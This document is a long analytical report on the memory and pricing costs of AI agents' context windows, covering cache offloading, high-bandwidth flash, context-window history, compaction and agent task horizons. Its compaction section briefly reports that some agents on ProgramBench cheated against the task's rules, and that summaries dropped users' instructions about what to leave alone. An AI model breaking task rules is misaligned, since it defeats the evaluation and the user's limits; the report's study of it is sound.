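Google charges for storage by the hour, but we can't infer from the price which memory it uses. Storage for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour. If Gemini needs 2 KB per token, as Pope estimated, that comes to $2.25 per gigabyte-hour, while HBM costs about one cent per gigabyte-hour at $2 per GPU-hour. Even at K2.6's 35 KB per token, Google would be charging about 12 times the cost of HBM. Customers also pay $0.20 per million tokens to read stored context, compared with $2 for fresh input. For 100,000 tokens, an hour of storage costs 45 cents and a read costs 2 cents, while sending the tokens again costs 20 cents, so storage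 saves money only for pauses of less than 24 minutes.

These prices still affect how developers run agents. Anthropic counts the five-minute cache lifetime from the start of each request and renews it for free whenever a request reuses the cache. An agent that calls the model every few seconds can therefore keep its cache indefinitely, but one that waits six minutes for a test suite may lose it. On Opus 5.5, reading 100,000 cached tokens costs 2 cents, and writing them again costs 50 cents. Caching them for an hour from the start would have added 30 cents, so a single long pause is enough to justify it.

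### The link to storage

Offloading frees HBM but adds traffic between the GPUs and storage. *DualPath*, a February 2026 paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, found that this traffic had become the bottleneck. Its data came from agents that DeepSeek was training, with contexts capped at 64,000 tokens. On average, a session had 157 turns, and a turn had 32,700 tokens of context, only 429 of them new. The server could reuse 98.7 percent of the context, so each turn needed little arithmetic but a large cache.

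For DeepSeek-V3.2, the server had to load about 22 GB of cache for every PFLOP of computation (a million billion operations). A link that carries 50 GB per second can therefore load enough cache for about 2.3 PFLOP per second. Eight H100s can perform 7.9 PFLOP per second even without their faster 8-bit arithmetic, so they would be idle more than two-thirds of the time.

The amount of cache a server has to load per unit of computation varies a lot between models. Across contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, it is about 5 GB per PFLOP for the older DeepSeek-V3, 13 to 36 for V3.2, and 117 to 267 for Qwen2.5-32B, which has a conventional cache stored at 16 bits. The figure is higher for V3.2 than for V3 because V3.2's sparse attention reduces the arithmetic without reducing the cache that the server has to load.

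DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate machines, each with its own storage link. Only the prefill machines loaded caches from storage, so their links were saturated while those of the decode machines were mostly idle. DualPath lets a decode machine also load a cache and pass it to the prefill machine over the network that connects the GPUs, which has eight times the bandwidth of the storage link. That network also carries the model's own traffic, so the system reserves about 99 percent of the capacity for that traffic when cache transfers compete with it. A scheduler sends each load to the side with the shorter queue.

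With this system, batches of agents finished up to 1.87 times as fast. In tests with agents arriving continuously, the servers handled 1.96 times as many per second on average while staying within set limits on delay. Some of the batch gain came from changes other than the second path. Processing prefill one layer at a time, which saves HBM, cut completion time by 17 percent. Adding the second path brought the total cut to 38 percent, and better scheduling brought it to 46 percent.

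The strongest evidence that the storage link was the bottleneck comes from comparing setups with different numbers of machines. DualPath with one prefill and one decode machine performed about as well as the original software with two prefill machines and one decode machine. Both setups could load caches over two storage links, and the larger one's extra GPUs made little difference.

The tests assumed that tools respond instantly, so they measured cache loading without long pauses. At the highest rate tested for V3.2, the active sessions held 681 GB of cache in total. Pauses don't reduce the work each agent needs, so if they made sessions *r* times as long, the arrival rate should stay about the same and the stored caches should grow by a factor of *r*. *DualPath* instead estimates that the servers could accept *r* times as many agents per second, which would make the stored caches grow by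 a factor of *r*². For sessions ten times as long, that would mean about 68 TB of storage instead of 6.8 TB.

### High-bandwidth flash and shared context storage

Memory makers are developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips beside the GPU, much like HBM. Baek and colleagues expect one stack to hold about 512 GB and read 1.6 TB per second. That is roughly the speed of an HBM4 stack and eight to ten times its capacity. In a September 2026 study, they simulated a B200 with 3 TB of this flash added. They replayed recorded coding sessions on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, with contexts that peaked at 16,700 tokens and invented pauses that averaged 23 seconds.

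In the simulation, caches moved to flash only when HBM was full and returned to HBM before decode began. With 48 agents generating at once, their caches made up 3 percent of the stored data but accounted for 98 percent of the reading. The number of sessions that fit on a GPU rose from 165 to 3,900.

That 24-fold gain compares flash with having no second tier, but servers already have DRAM. The gain is also in how many sessions fit, which is more than the GPU could serve without queues. Each token took 14 milliseconds with 48 agents generating, so the 214-token median output in Zhu and colleagues' sessions would take 3 seconds. If each agent then paused for 23 seconds, about 420 sessions would keep all 48 places busy. The rest of the flash would be useful only for longer pauses, such as when users leave a session open overnight.

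Users also wouldn't notice the faster resumption. With 48 agents generating, restoring a cache added about 0.1 milliseconds from flash, 1 millisecond from DRAM over NVIDIA's fast link and 7 milliseconds over an ordinary PCIe link, while recomputing it added about 14 milliseconds. Loading a 100,000-token context for this model over PCIe would take about 150 milliseconds, far less than the roughly 3 seconds Codex takes to produce its first token.

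Flash wears out as it is rewritten, but the wear looks manageable. Baek and colleagues estimate a lifetime of about 20 years with 48 active agents, and about 8 years under the heaviest load. Power may be a bigger problem. *MemExplorer* assumes that high-bandwidth flash draws about 300 milliwatts per gigabyte even when idle, or more than 900 watts for 3 TB. Baek and colleagues count only the power used for reading.

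NVIDIA's CMX platform puts conventional flash drives in a rack that many GPUs share. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) gives its capacity as about 9,600 TB per rack, enough for 2.7 million K2.6 sessions of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA's software controls which parts of each cache stay in HBM and which go to DRAM, local drives or CMX. Dedicated processors manage the drives without many of the safeguards of ordinary storage, because a server can rebuild a lost cache.

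NVIDIA advertises up to five times the tokens per second and power efficiency of "traditional storage-based approaches", meaning general-purpose storage, not DRAM. Its overview doesn't give the speed at which a GPU can read from CMX, which may matter more than capacity if the storage link is the bottleneck, as it was in *DualPath*. NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX* reports that partners expected to offer systems of this design in the second half of 2026.

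### Active sessions still need fast memory

Offloading helps only while an agent is waiting. Once it resumes, reading K2.6's 3.5 GB cache for every token at 35 tokens per second requires 122 GB per second. A B200's HBM could supply about 65 such agents at full speed, ignoring the bandwidth needed to read the weights. The 450 GB per second link to DRAM could supply three, and a 64 GB per second PCIe link couldn't supply one.

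Sparse attention relaxes this limit. If a model read only a tenth of its cache for each token, the link to DRAM could supply about 37 agents. Flash would benefit less because it reads data in pages of tens of kilobytes. The cache entries that DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects take about 576 bytes each, so if they were scattered, nearly all the data read from flash would go unused.

High-bandwidth flash has enough bandwidth to serve active sessions directly, but reading each bit takes several times as much energy as it does with HBM. Baek and colleagues estimate that keeping all caches in flash would add 7.6 kilowatts to the power draw of a server with eight GPUs, so they propose using flash alongside HBM rather than replacing it.

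The gain from offloading therefore depends on how long agents spend waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the model was working for about 41 percent of the time between a request and its answer. If HBM capacity were the only limit, moving every waiting agent's cache elsewhere would let a server handle at most about 2.4 times as many requests at once. The gain would be larger if we also counted the time agents spend waiting for people, but a server already short of bandwidth would gain nothing.

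### When a server loses or misses the cache

All these savings disappear if the server can't find the cache when the agent resumes. If one call in a hundred lost its whole cache, a server handling calls like the median one in Zhu and colleagues' sessions would process an extra 1,190 tokens per call on average, more than doubling its prefill.

Eviction is one reason servers have to recompute agents' caches. A server with no second tier of memory discards the caches it used least recently, which usually belong to agents waiting for slow tools. Recomputing those caches delays other agents, whose own caches then stay in memory for longer. In Baek and colleagues' simulation, recomputation more than doubled the cost of a turn when 128 agents were generating at once.

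Sometimes the cache still exists, but the new prompt no longer matches it. A server can reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs, so an updated clock time near the start of the prompt prevents reuse of almost everything after it. According to Anthropic, changing a tool's definition in the original list invalidates the entire cache. Compaction also replaces earlier context with a summary, which the server has to process from scratch. Anthropic makes a cache available only after the first response begins, so a user who launches ten subagents at once with the same 50,000-token opening could pay to process it ten times.

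Requests can also reach a machine that doesn't hold their cache. OpenAI stores caches on individual machines and warns that traffic above 15 requests per minute can spill over to others. The requests that spill over need full prefill, as in the AgentX test with a 28.8 percent hit rate. Sending every request back to its original machine avoids this, but then some requests wait in a queue while other machines are idle. Waiting helps the agent only if it takes less time than the prefill it avoids.

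These failures may not show up on customers' bills. For its recent models, OpenAI charges the cached price for the whole guaranteed lifetime but does not promise that the server will actually reuse the stored cache, so hit rates calculated from billing data can be higher than the real ones. Shared storage such as CMX would make routing errors less harmful, because any machine could load the cache instead of rebuilding it, provided the storage link had spare bandwidth.

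## How much context a month of work would need

The agents measured so far worked with contexts of at most about a million tokens. If agents needed a hundred times as much, memory would be a far more serious limit. Patel raised that possibility with Reiner Pope in April 2026, recalling an earlier interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested that AI could learn what it needs from its context. If that is right, Patel said, an agent that matches an employee who has worked with you for a month needs a context of about 100 million tokens. Pope replied that memory bandwidth makes very long contexts too expensive and that he saw no good solution.

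### The argument in four premises

Neither of them set it out formally, but the strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. To do most jobs well, an agent has to learn on the job.
2. It can do this by keeping its experience in its context, without any change to its weights.
3. A month of experience takes about 100 million tokens.
4. The hardware has to reread the context for every new token, and memory bandwidth is improving too slowly to make 100 million tokens affordable.

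The argument that memory bandwidth prevents agents from doing the work of an experienced employee requires context to be the only practical way for them to learn, but its second premise is only that context is one way. Agents might also learn by keeping summaries or updating their weights, which the next section covers. In the interview with Patel, Amodei named longer context as one idea among several, and saw a good chance that models would be able to learn on the job within a year or two.

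Pope runs a chip company and Patel has invested in it, so both could gain if buyers decided that existing chips have a memory problem. Pope's equations are easy to check, but his judgment of what customers would find too expensive is harder to verify.

The first premise is also disputed. Patel told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build tools for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models' work was perhaps a seven out of ten, and he couldn't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei answered that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it reads the code into its context and immediately learns what might take a new engineer six months. Patel countered that a codebase is an external memory that few other jobs have. That seems right, and it suggests that learning on the job matters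 most where nobody has written the knowledge down.

On the second premise, Amodei described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning, but possibly good enough when combined with what models learn in training.

### Why estimates of a month's context differ so much

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The table converts them to a common period.

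| What goes into the context | Estimate | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Text a person reads, at 30,000 tokens a day | 15 million for 500 days | 0.9 million |
| Text plus inner speech (Epoch AI) | 35 million for a year | 3 million |
| Not specified (Patel, to Amodei) | 10 to 100 million for six months | 2 to 17 million |
| Not specified (Patel, to Pope) | 100 million for a month | 100 million |
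| Continuous screen recording (Epoch AI) | 10 billion for eight months | 1.3 billion |

For text and speech, Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers. It adds 60,000 tokens for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words per minute. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day and counts every day of the year. At that rate a million tokens last ten days, which fits Amodei's remark that a million tokens can be days of human learning. The lowest estimate leaves out the thinking.

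The screen recording takes two images per second, at 250 tokens each, around the clock. Most of those images would be nearly identical to the one before. Recording only during 22 eight-hour workdays would reduce the month's total to about 320 million tokens. Keeping one image a minute during those hours would take 120,000 tokens a day, close to Epoch AI's figure for text and speech. The token count therefore depends more on how often images are saved than on whether the record uses text or images.

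Patel gave no basis for either of his figures, and they imply very different rates, but the higher one is plausible for a complete record of an agent's own work. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median call added 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. With the timings given earlier, an agent would make about 220 calls and add about 240,000 tokens an hour. That comes to 42 million tokens in a month of eight-hour workdays, or about 170 million if the agent never stopped. This calculation multiplies medians, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

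An agent's complete log for a month is thus about thirty times as long as Epoch AI's estimate of what a person reads and thinks. Much of the log would be file listings, old versions of code and the output of tests since rerun. An agent would need Patel's 100 million tokens to use the whole log, but could work with about 3 million if it needed only what an attentive colleague might have read and thought.

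### The cost of 100 million tokens

The table below shows what a 100-million-token context would require on the GB200 rack from earlier sections. The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM and reads it at 576 TB per second. The three cache sizes are Pope's estimate for Gemini 3.1 and the figures for Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3 70B. The last two columns assume a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and apply Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware. The first row also assumes the model's weights take up 500 GB, as K2.6's do.

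| Cache per token | Storage | Time to read it once | Agents served at 35 tokens per second | Rent per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 KB | 200 GB | 0.35 ms | 17 | $8.50 |
| 35 KB | 3.5 TB | 6.1 ms | 1 | $144 |
| 328 KB | 33 TB | 57 ms | None | $432, at about 5 tokens per second |

One agent with Llama 3 70B's cache would need three racks working in turn, so it would be slow as well as expensive. Pope's conclusion is correct for a model like that.

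One K2.6 agent would need a whole rack and cost about a hundred times as much as an agent with a million tokens of context. Few employers would pay $144 an hour for routine work, but the price might be acceptable for valuable research or engineering, because at 35 tokens per second the agent would write 126,000 tokens an hour, more than Epoch AI's imagined worker reads and thinks in a day. At 2 KB per token, the agent would cost $8.50 an hour, which would be affordable for much ordinary office work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need only 89 GB for the same context, and because it uses sparse attention, it would not have to read all of that for each token.

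The number of tokens matters as much as the bytes per token. If a month needed only 3 million tokens, a K2.6 agent's cache would take 105 GB, the rack could serve 34 agents at 35 tokens per second, and each agent would cost about $4 an hour.

These rents cover generating text, but a context this long would also be hard to move or replace. With storage links like those in *DualPath*, reloading K2.6's 3.5 TB cache would take about 8 seconds, twice the median pause between calls in AgentX, so the operator would probably have to leave the cache in HBM during most pauses.

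Losing the cache would be worse, because rebuilding all 100 million tokens would occupy the rack for about eight hours, even at its full stated speed. Pope ignored the arithmetic of attention, which he said becomes noticeable only at millions of tokens, but at 100 million it dominates prefill. Epoch AI's figures imply that attention in K2.6's prefill takes roughly 0.05 microseconds per new token when the context is 8,500 tokens long. During the rebuild, the context would average 50 million tokens, and each new token would take about 0.3 milliseconds.

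Such an agent would look even more expensive at today's prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading cached context. At that rate, each call with 100 million tokens would cost $20, and a request that took 300 calls would cost $6,000. Yet on the K2.6 rack, writing the median output of 214 tokens would take about 6 seconds and cost 24 cents in rent. Fable may be a much larger model, and Anthropic's price has to cover storage and profit, but an 80-fold gap suggests that prices set for short contexts are a poor guide to the cost of very long ones.

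### Context windows since 2018

Pope's main evidence that memory limits context was the history of context windows. He said they jumped from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4, and had stayed there for a year or two. He took that range to be where costs are reasonably balanced.

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* reports that the context length of OpenAI's models grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to 2,048 in 2020 and 128,000 in 2023. That is an average threefold increase each year, though Rickard describes it as doubling every year.

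Epoch AI then found that the longest context windows grew much faster from mid-2023, by about 30-fold a year. In its data, GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens in June 2023, Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 that November, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million in May 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Scout set the last record, 10 million, in April 2025. But on two tests of long-context ability, Scout reached 80 percent accuracy only on inputs of up to about 464 tokens. Without Scout, the record stayed at 2 million from May 2024 until the data ended in June 2025.

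The leading models of late 2026 all accept about a million tokens. If windows had kept growing 30 times a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million, they would now hold about 10 billion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give Gemini 4 Argon 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for the model released in September.

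Pope was right that growth had stalled, but his figure was too low. Gemini had accepted at least a million tokens since 2024, and Anthropic made its million-token window generally available in March 2026, a month before the interview was published.

The table gives current prices per million tokens. The GPT-6 Astra prices come from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The context window in the first row is Fable 5.1's.

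| Model | Window | New input | Cached input | Output | Rereading 900,000 cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to 272,000 tokens | | $10 | $1 | $50 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, above 272,000 tokens | 1.05 million | $20 | $2 | $75 | $1.80 |

Only OpenAI's model in this table still costs more per token when the context is long. Anthropic used to charge twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output above 200,000 tokens. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing* reports that the company ended this surcharge when it made the longer window generally available. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a surcharge above 200,000 tokens, but Gemini 4 Argon costs the same per token at any length.

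Argon's price is flat up to a million tokens, so it lacks the price step from which Pope estimated Gemini's cache. If we apply his method to Argon and keep his other guesses, the model would read at most about 330 bytes per token of context, a fifth of his earlier estimate. Google may have reduced memory reads by that much, or it may have stopped matching its prices to its costs.

### Why windows have stayed near a million tokens

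Memory cost held back longer windows at first. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted 10 million tokens but chose not to release it because of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Companies still limit long contexts. In the Gemini app, free users get 32,000 tokens, users on the cheapest paid plan get 128,000, and those on higher plans get a million, according to AI Toolbox (2026). The same models accept a million tokens from developers who pay by the token, so the app's smaller limits must come from cost or marketing.

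DeepSeek's history also partly supports the memory explanation. DeepSeek-V3 accepted about 130,000 tokens. The V4 models, whose caches are at most a tenth the size of V3.2's, accept a million. But V4.1-Flash's window is still a million tokens, even though its cache per token is a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. If memory alone set the limit, we would expect a window of about 4 million.

Anthropic's price cuts are also hard to reconcile with memory costs so high that it can't afford to offer more than a million tokens of context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists cached input at $1 per million tokens in June 2026. The price fell to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 in September, and then to $0.20 with Fable 5.2. The price of rereading context therefore fell by 80% in about half a year, while the price of new input fell by only 20%. Anthropic did not announce a longer window in that time. Some of the cut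 in the cached price may reflect competition.

Another explanation is that models use long contexts badly, so a longer window would be of little value. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models on tasks of constant difficulty and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.1 accepted a million tokens but reached 80 percent accuracy only on inputs of up to about 2,400. Understanding AI suspects that removing clutter from the context can ease the problem but not solve it, and that reasoning over much longer contexts may require a new kind of model.

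This explanation is weaker now than it was in 2025. Epoch AI found that the input length at which the best models reach 80 percent accuracy grew more than 250-fold in nine months, with the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 877,000 tokens. The measure is erratic, since earlier versions of the same model scored 122,500 in March, 13,600 in April and 25,700 in May. But the DeepSeek tests described earlier also suggest that leading models can find things in a million tokens. Finding an item is easier than learning a job from experience, however, and there are no comparable results for 10 or 100 million tokens.

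Developers may also lack suitable training data. Amodei told Patel that quality can fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and that training on long contexts may be harder. A context of 100 million tokens would hold about a thousand novels, and very few texts of that length exist in which the end depends on details from the beginning. Records of agents' own work could supply some, but each would take weeks to produce. Patel added that the same amount of computing covers fewer examples when each one is longer. Amodei called all this an engineering problem rather than a research problem, and said nothing prevents longer contexts from working. This explanation is plausible but has the least evidence behind it, because neither he nor Patel gave any measurements.

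The last possibility is that few customers want longer windows. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' sessions used about an eighth of what the largest windows allow, though about one Claude Code call in a hundred came close to the limit. Codex's contexts levelled off below the length at which GPT-6 Astra's price rises. If OpenAI capped them there to control costs, the low usage partly reflects high prices and isn't independent evidence of weak demand. Agents can also do long tasks without longer windows. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work, although its window holds only one million.

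None of these three companies offers a 10-million-token window, even at a high price, although companies already sell faster generation at a premium. At Fable 5.2's rate for cached input, rereading 10 million tokens would cost $2 per call, no more than GPT-6 Astra's current price for one million. Some company should be selling such a window if memory cost were the only obstacle, which suggests that quality, training or demand is also limiting window size, though we can't tell which. Memory cost could become the main limit again if models learned to use 100 million tokens well, because a K2.6 agent with a context that long would still need a rack to itself.

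## Running long tasks with a short context

An agent that works for a month may not need a month of tokens in its context. After a month on a project, human engineers remember the main decisions and know where to look up the rest. If agents can work the same way, few would need the 100-million-token context described in the last section.

### What the substitutes do, and what they lose

Most coding agents rely on compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the context fills 90 to 95 percent of the window, and that the model normally writes the summary itself. The agent loses anything the summary leaves out unless it is stored elsewhere. Each summary also builds on the one before, so losses add up. Another method, which takes less compute, replaces old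 tool outputs with a placeholder and keeps the rest. The agent can then see that it ran a test, but not what the test printed.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that the best summaries briefed the agent on the remaining work rather than faithfully recording what it had already done. They contained a copy of the task, the agent's next steps, a plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to useful files.

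An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. The code it writes serves as notes too, since it records most of the progress so far. Notes take up no HBM until the agent reads them, but the agent has to guess what will matter, and later has to know that there is something to look up.

In retrieval, a program searches a large stored collection of text for passages that match the current request and adds only those to the context. This works poorly when the useful passage doesn't resemble the request, or when the answer depends on the whole collection.

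Sub-agents divide the reading, and each returns only a short report. The main agent doesn't receive the evidence behind the report, so it can't detect when a sub-agent has left out a detail. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a related method, Context-Folding, which trains one agent to branch off for a subtask and then collapse the steps into a summary. Context-Folding needs about a tenth as much active context.

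With recursive calls, a program stores a long text as a variable, and the model writes code that splits the text and calls the model again on each piece. The model can then process every line, although no single call includes the whole text. It can easily miss connections between distant pieces unless the code compares them. Salle and colleagues cite a result from *Recursive Language Models*, the paper that introduced the method, which shows where compaction fails. A GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents usually contain the answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

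### Full history against compaction

Belcak and colleagues ran the same simple agent with its full history and with compaction at several context limits. The table shows their results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs. Tokens are in millions and include cached input. Costs are at list prices.

| Context limit | Opus 4.5: solved | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: solved | Tokens | Cost |
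|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0% | 444 | $420 | 84.4% | 120 | $168 |
| 48,000 | 73.6% | 359 | $380 | 88.8% | 116 | $186 |
| 32,000 | 72.0% | 284 | $360 | 85.0% | 95 | $184 |
| 24,000 | 74.8% | 193 | $296 | 85.0% | 83 | $189 |
| 16,000 | 68.8% | 160 | $313 | 84.6% | 71 | $203 |

Compaction hardly affected accuracy. It cut the bill for Opus by up to 30 percent but raised the bill for Sol by 10 to 21 percent, because Sol wrote more output, and output tokens cost the most. Belcak and colleagues also estimate that customers would pay 2.2 to 8.8 times less on long tasks if prices followed the cost of serving each context length.

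The hardware measurements behind the estimates are more reliable. A group of H100s running Kimi K2.6 generated 5.6 times as many tokens per second with a 16,000-token context window as with a 256,000-token one.

Across six benchmarks of long tasks, compaction changed scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points. The consistent losses were on FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Both models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower on it at every limit. Cache eviction also hurt performance most on a task that required collecting many separate facts.

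In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated its summary and started again with an empty context. Opus solved 70.2 percent of the SWE-bench tasks this way, about the same as with its full history. Sol solved 82.4 percent, 2 points lower than with its full history. The median task never needed more than about 8,000 tokens of context at once.

Most of these tasks were short, however. The median SWE-bench run with full history reached only 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for Sol, so a typical run never compacted at the 48,000 limit. The experiment shows that agents can do hour-scale work in small context windows, but gives little evidence about work that would fill a large one.

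Salle and colleagues tested longer runs, giving agents up to ten hours to reproduce a research paper's code (PaperBench) or improve a small language model (PostTrainBench), and six hours to rebuild a program without seeing its source code (ProgramBench). The researchers triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the OpenAI models compacted their context an average of 15 to 28 times per run.

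Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both accept about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more training in continuing work from a summary. The tests covered only three research papers and two programs, with two runs per setting. Even at the highest threshold, most models compacted their context once or twice.

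Saving the full history to a file did not improve PaperBench scores. The two newer models scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In principle the file made compaction lossless, but an agent benefits from a saved history only if it finds the relevant part when it needs it.

Compaction also dropped some instructions, a loss the scores did not measure. ProgramBench prompts include three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and the tenth left out about two. The agents that cheated had started cheating before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they began.

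In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation.

Compacting too often can also cost more than it saves. *CTXAgent* (2026) tested a program that lets the agent manage its own context. In a 212-turn session, the program cost about 30 percent less than Claude Code. But with OpenAI's Sol model, it wrote five times as many output tokens as Codex and cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for Codex.

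### How well models use a full context

The alternative to compaction is a long context, which the model may use badly. Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that performance becomes less reliable as input grows, and newer experiments support this. Belcak and colleagues gave models long documents either in the prompt or as files that the agent could search and read in pieces. Across seven benchmarks, reading from files instead of the prompt changed Opus 4.5's scores by −0.4 to +40 points and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1 to 30.9 points.

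The largest gains probably make long contexts look more harmful than they are. Opus 4.5 accepts only 200,000 tokens, and some of the inputs ran to 500,000 or a million. The agents that read from files also had search tools, which are ideal for finding a sentence hidden in a long text. But Sol, which accepts more than a million tokens, also did better with files on every benchmark. The agents read hardly any more when the documents were longer, which suggests that most questions could be answered from a small part of the text.

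Compaction can help even when the context window isn't full. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a coding agent to decide when to compact. The trained agent solved more tasks than the untrained version at every budget, although the full history always fit in its 256,000-token window. Carrying out the compactions gave an advantage of 19.9 percent at a budget of $0.10 and 1.9 percent at $4.00, so the shorter context mainly reduced the cost of solving tasks.

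*CTXAgent* reports a similar result for Claude Code running Opus 5.5. With the million-token setting, the context reached 688,000 tokens instead of 277,000, and the session cost 53 percent more for the same answers. Epoch AI notes that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, models sometimes lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

### Task lengths have grown faster than context windows

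METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

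Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate, they would have grown about 180-fold from May 2024 to November 2026. The largest widely used context window held 2 million tokens in May 2024, and the leading models now accept about a million. Agents can therefore do much harder tasks now, even though the largest windows have not grown.

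Individual companies did lengthen their context windows, though. Anthropic's grew from 200,000 tokens in Opus 4.5 to a million in Opus 4.6, and the horizon more than doubled between the two models. Opus 4.6 improved in many other ways, so we can't tell how much the longer window contributed.

Time horizons also don't measure how long agents run or how many tokens they use. METR says agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. If an agent is four times as fast, a 12-hour task takes it three hours. At the 240,000 tokens an hour estimated in the last section, it would accumulate about 720,000 tokens, which still fits in a million-token window. Horizons of up to 12 hours are therefore weak evidence of whether agents can handle tasks that need more tokens than their windows hold. Two more doublings of the horizon would raise the total to nearly 3 million tokens.

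The estimate depends on the horizon itself, which is less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker on the tasks that call for judgment.

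METR's tasks also don't test much of what long contexts are for. They are self-contained, and METR compares its human testers to new hires with little knowledge of the project. A model could have a very long horizon on them and still be unable to learn a job over a month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal work's greater need for context could explain part of that gap, but so could vague goals and results that are hard to check.

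### The HAWK attack

One of the clearest examples of a long task completed under present limits is an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴.

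Several agents worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software, and sent each other messages. Two of them investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and they discussed it until both agreed that the attack was effective. Separate contexts may have helped, because one agent's mistake did not end the search. A researcher gave occasional guidance, including on how to keep track of ideas. Anthropic's account omits the size of each agent's context and how often the agents compacted.

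In a second project from the same account, agents improved an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. They wrote a billion tokens in about a week, a thousand times what a million-token window can hold. At 61 tokens per second, the Codex speed given earlier, that output would take about 27 agents working around the clock. The agents passed their knowledge on in writing. The session that produced the key idea began with a review of earlier agents' findings and ended with a report for later ones.

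This project also cost about $100,000. If the agents had instead shared a context of 100 million tokens and written 5,000 tokens per call, rereading the context at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input would have cost about $4 million.

Cryptography suits this way of working. Most of the necessary background is in published papers, and anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. The AES result was harder to check, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

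### How much memory traffic the substitutes save

Compaction and sub-agents reduce memory traffic because total cache reading grows with the square of a task's length. In a task twice as long, the agent writes twice as many tokens, and the context it rereads for each one is twice as long on average. Splitting the task into *k* equal parts with separate contexts cuts total cache reading by a factor of *k*.

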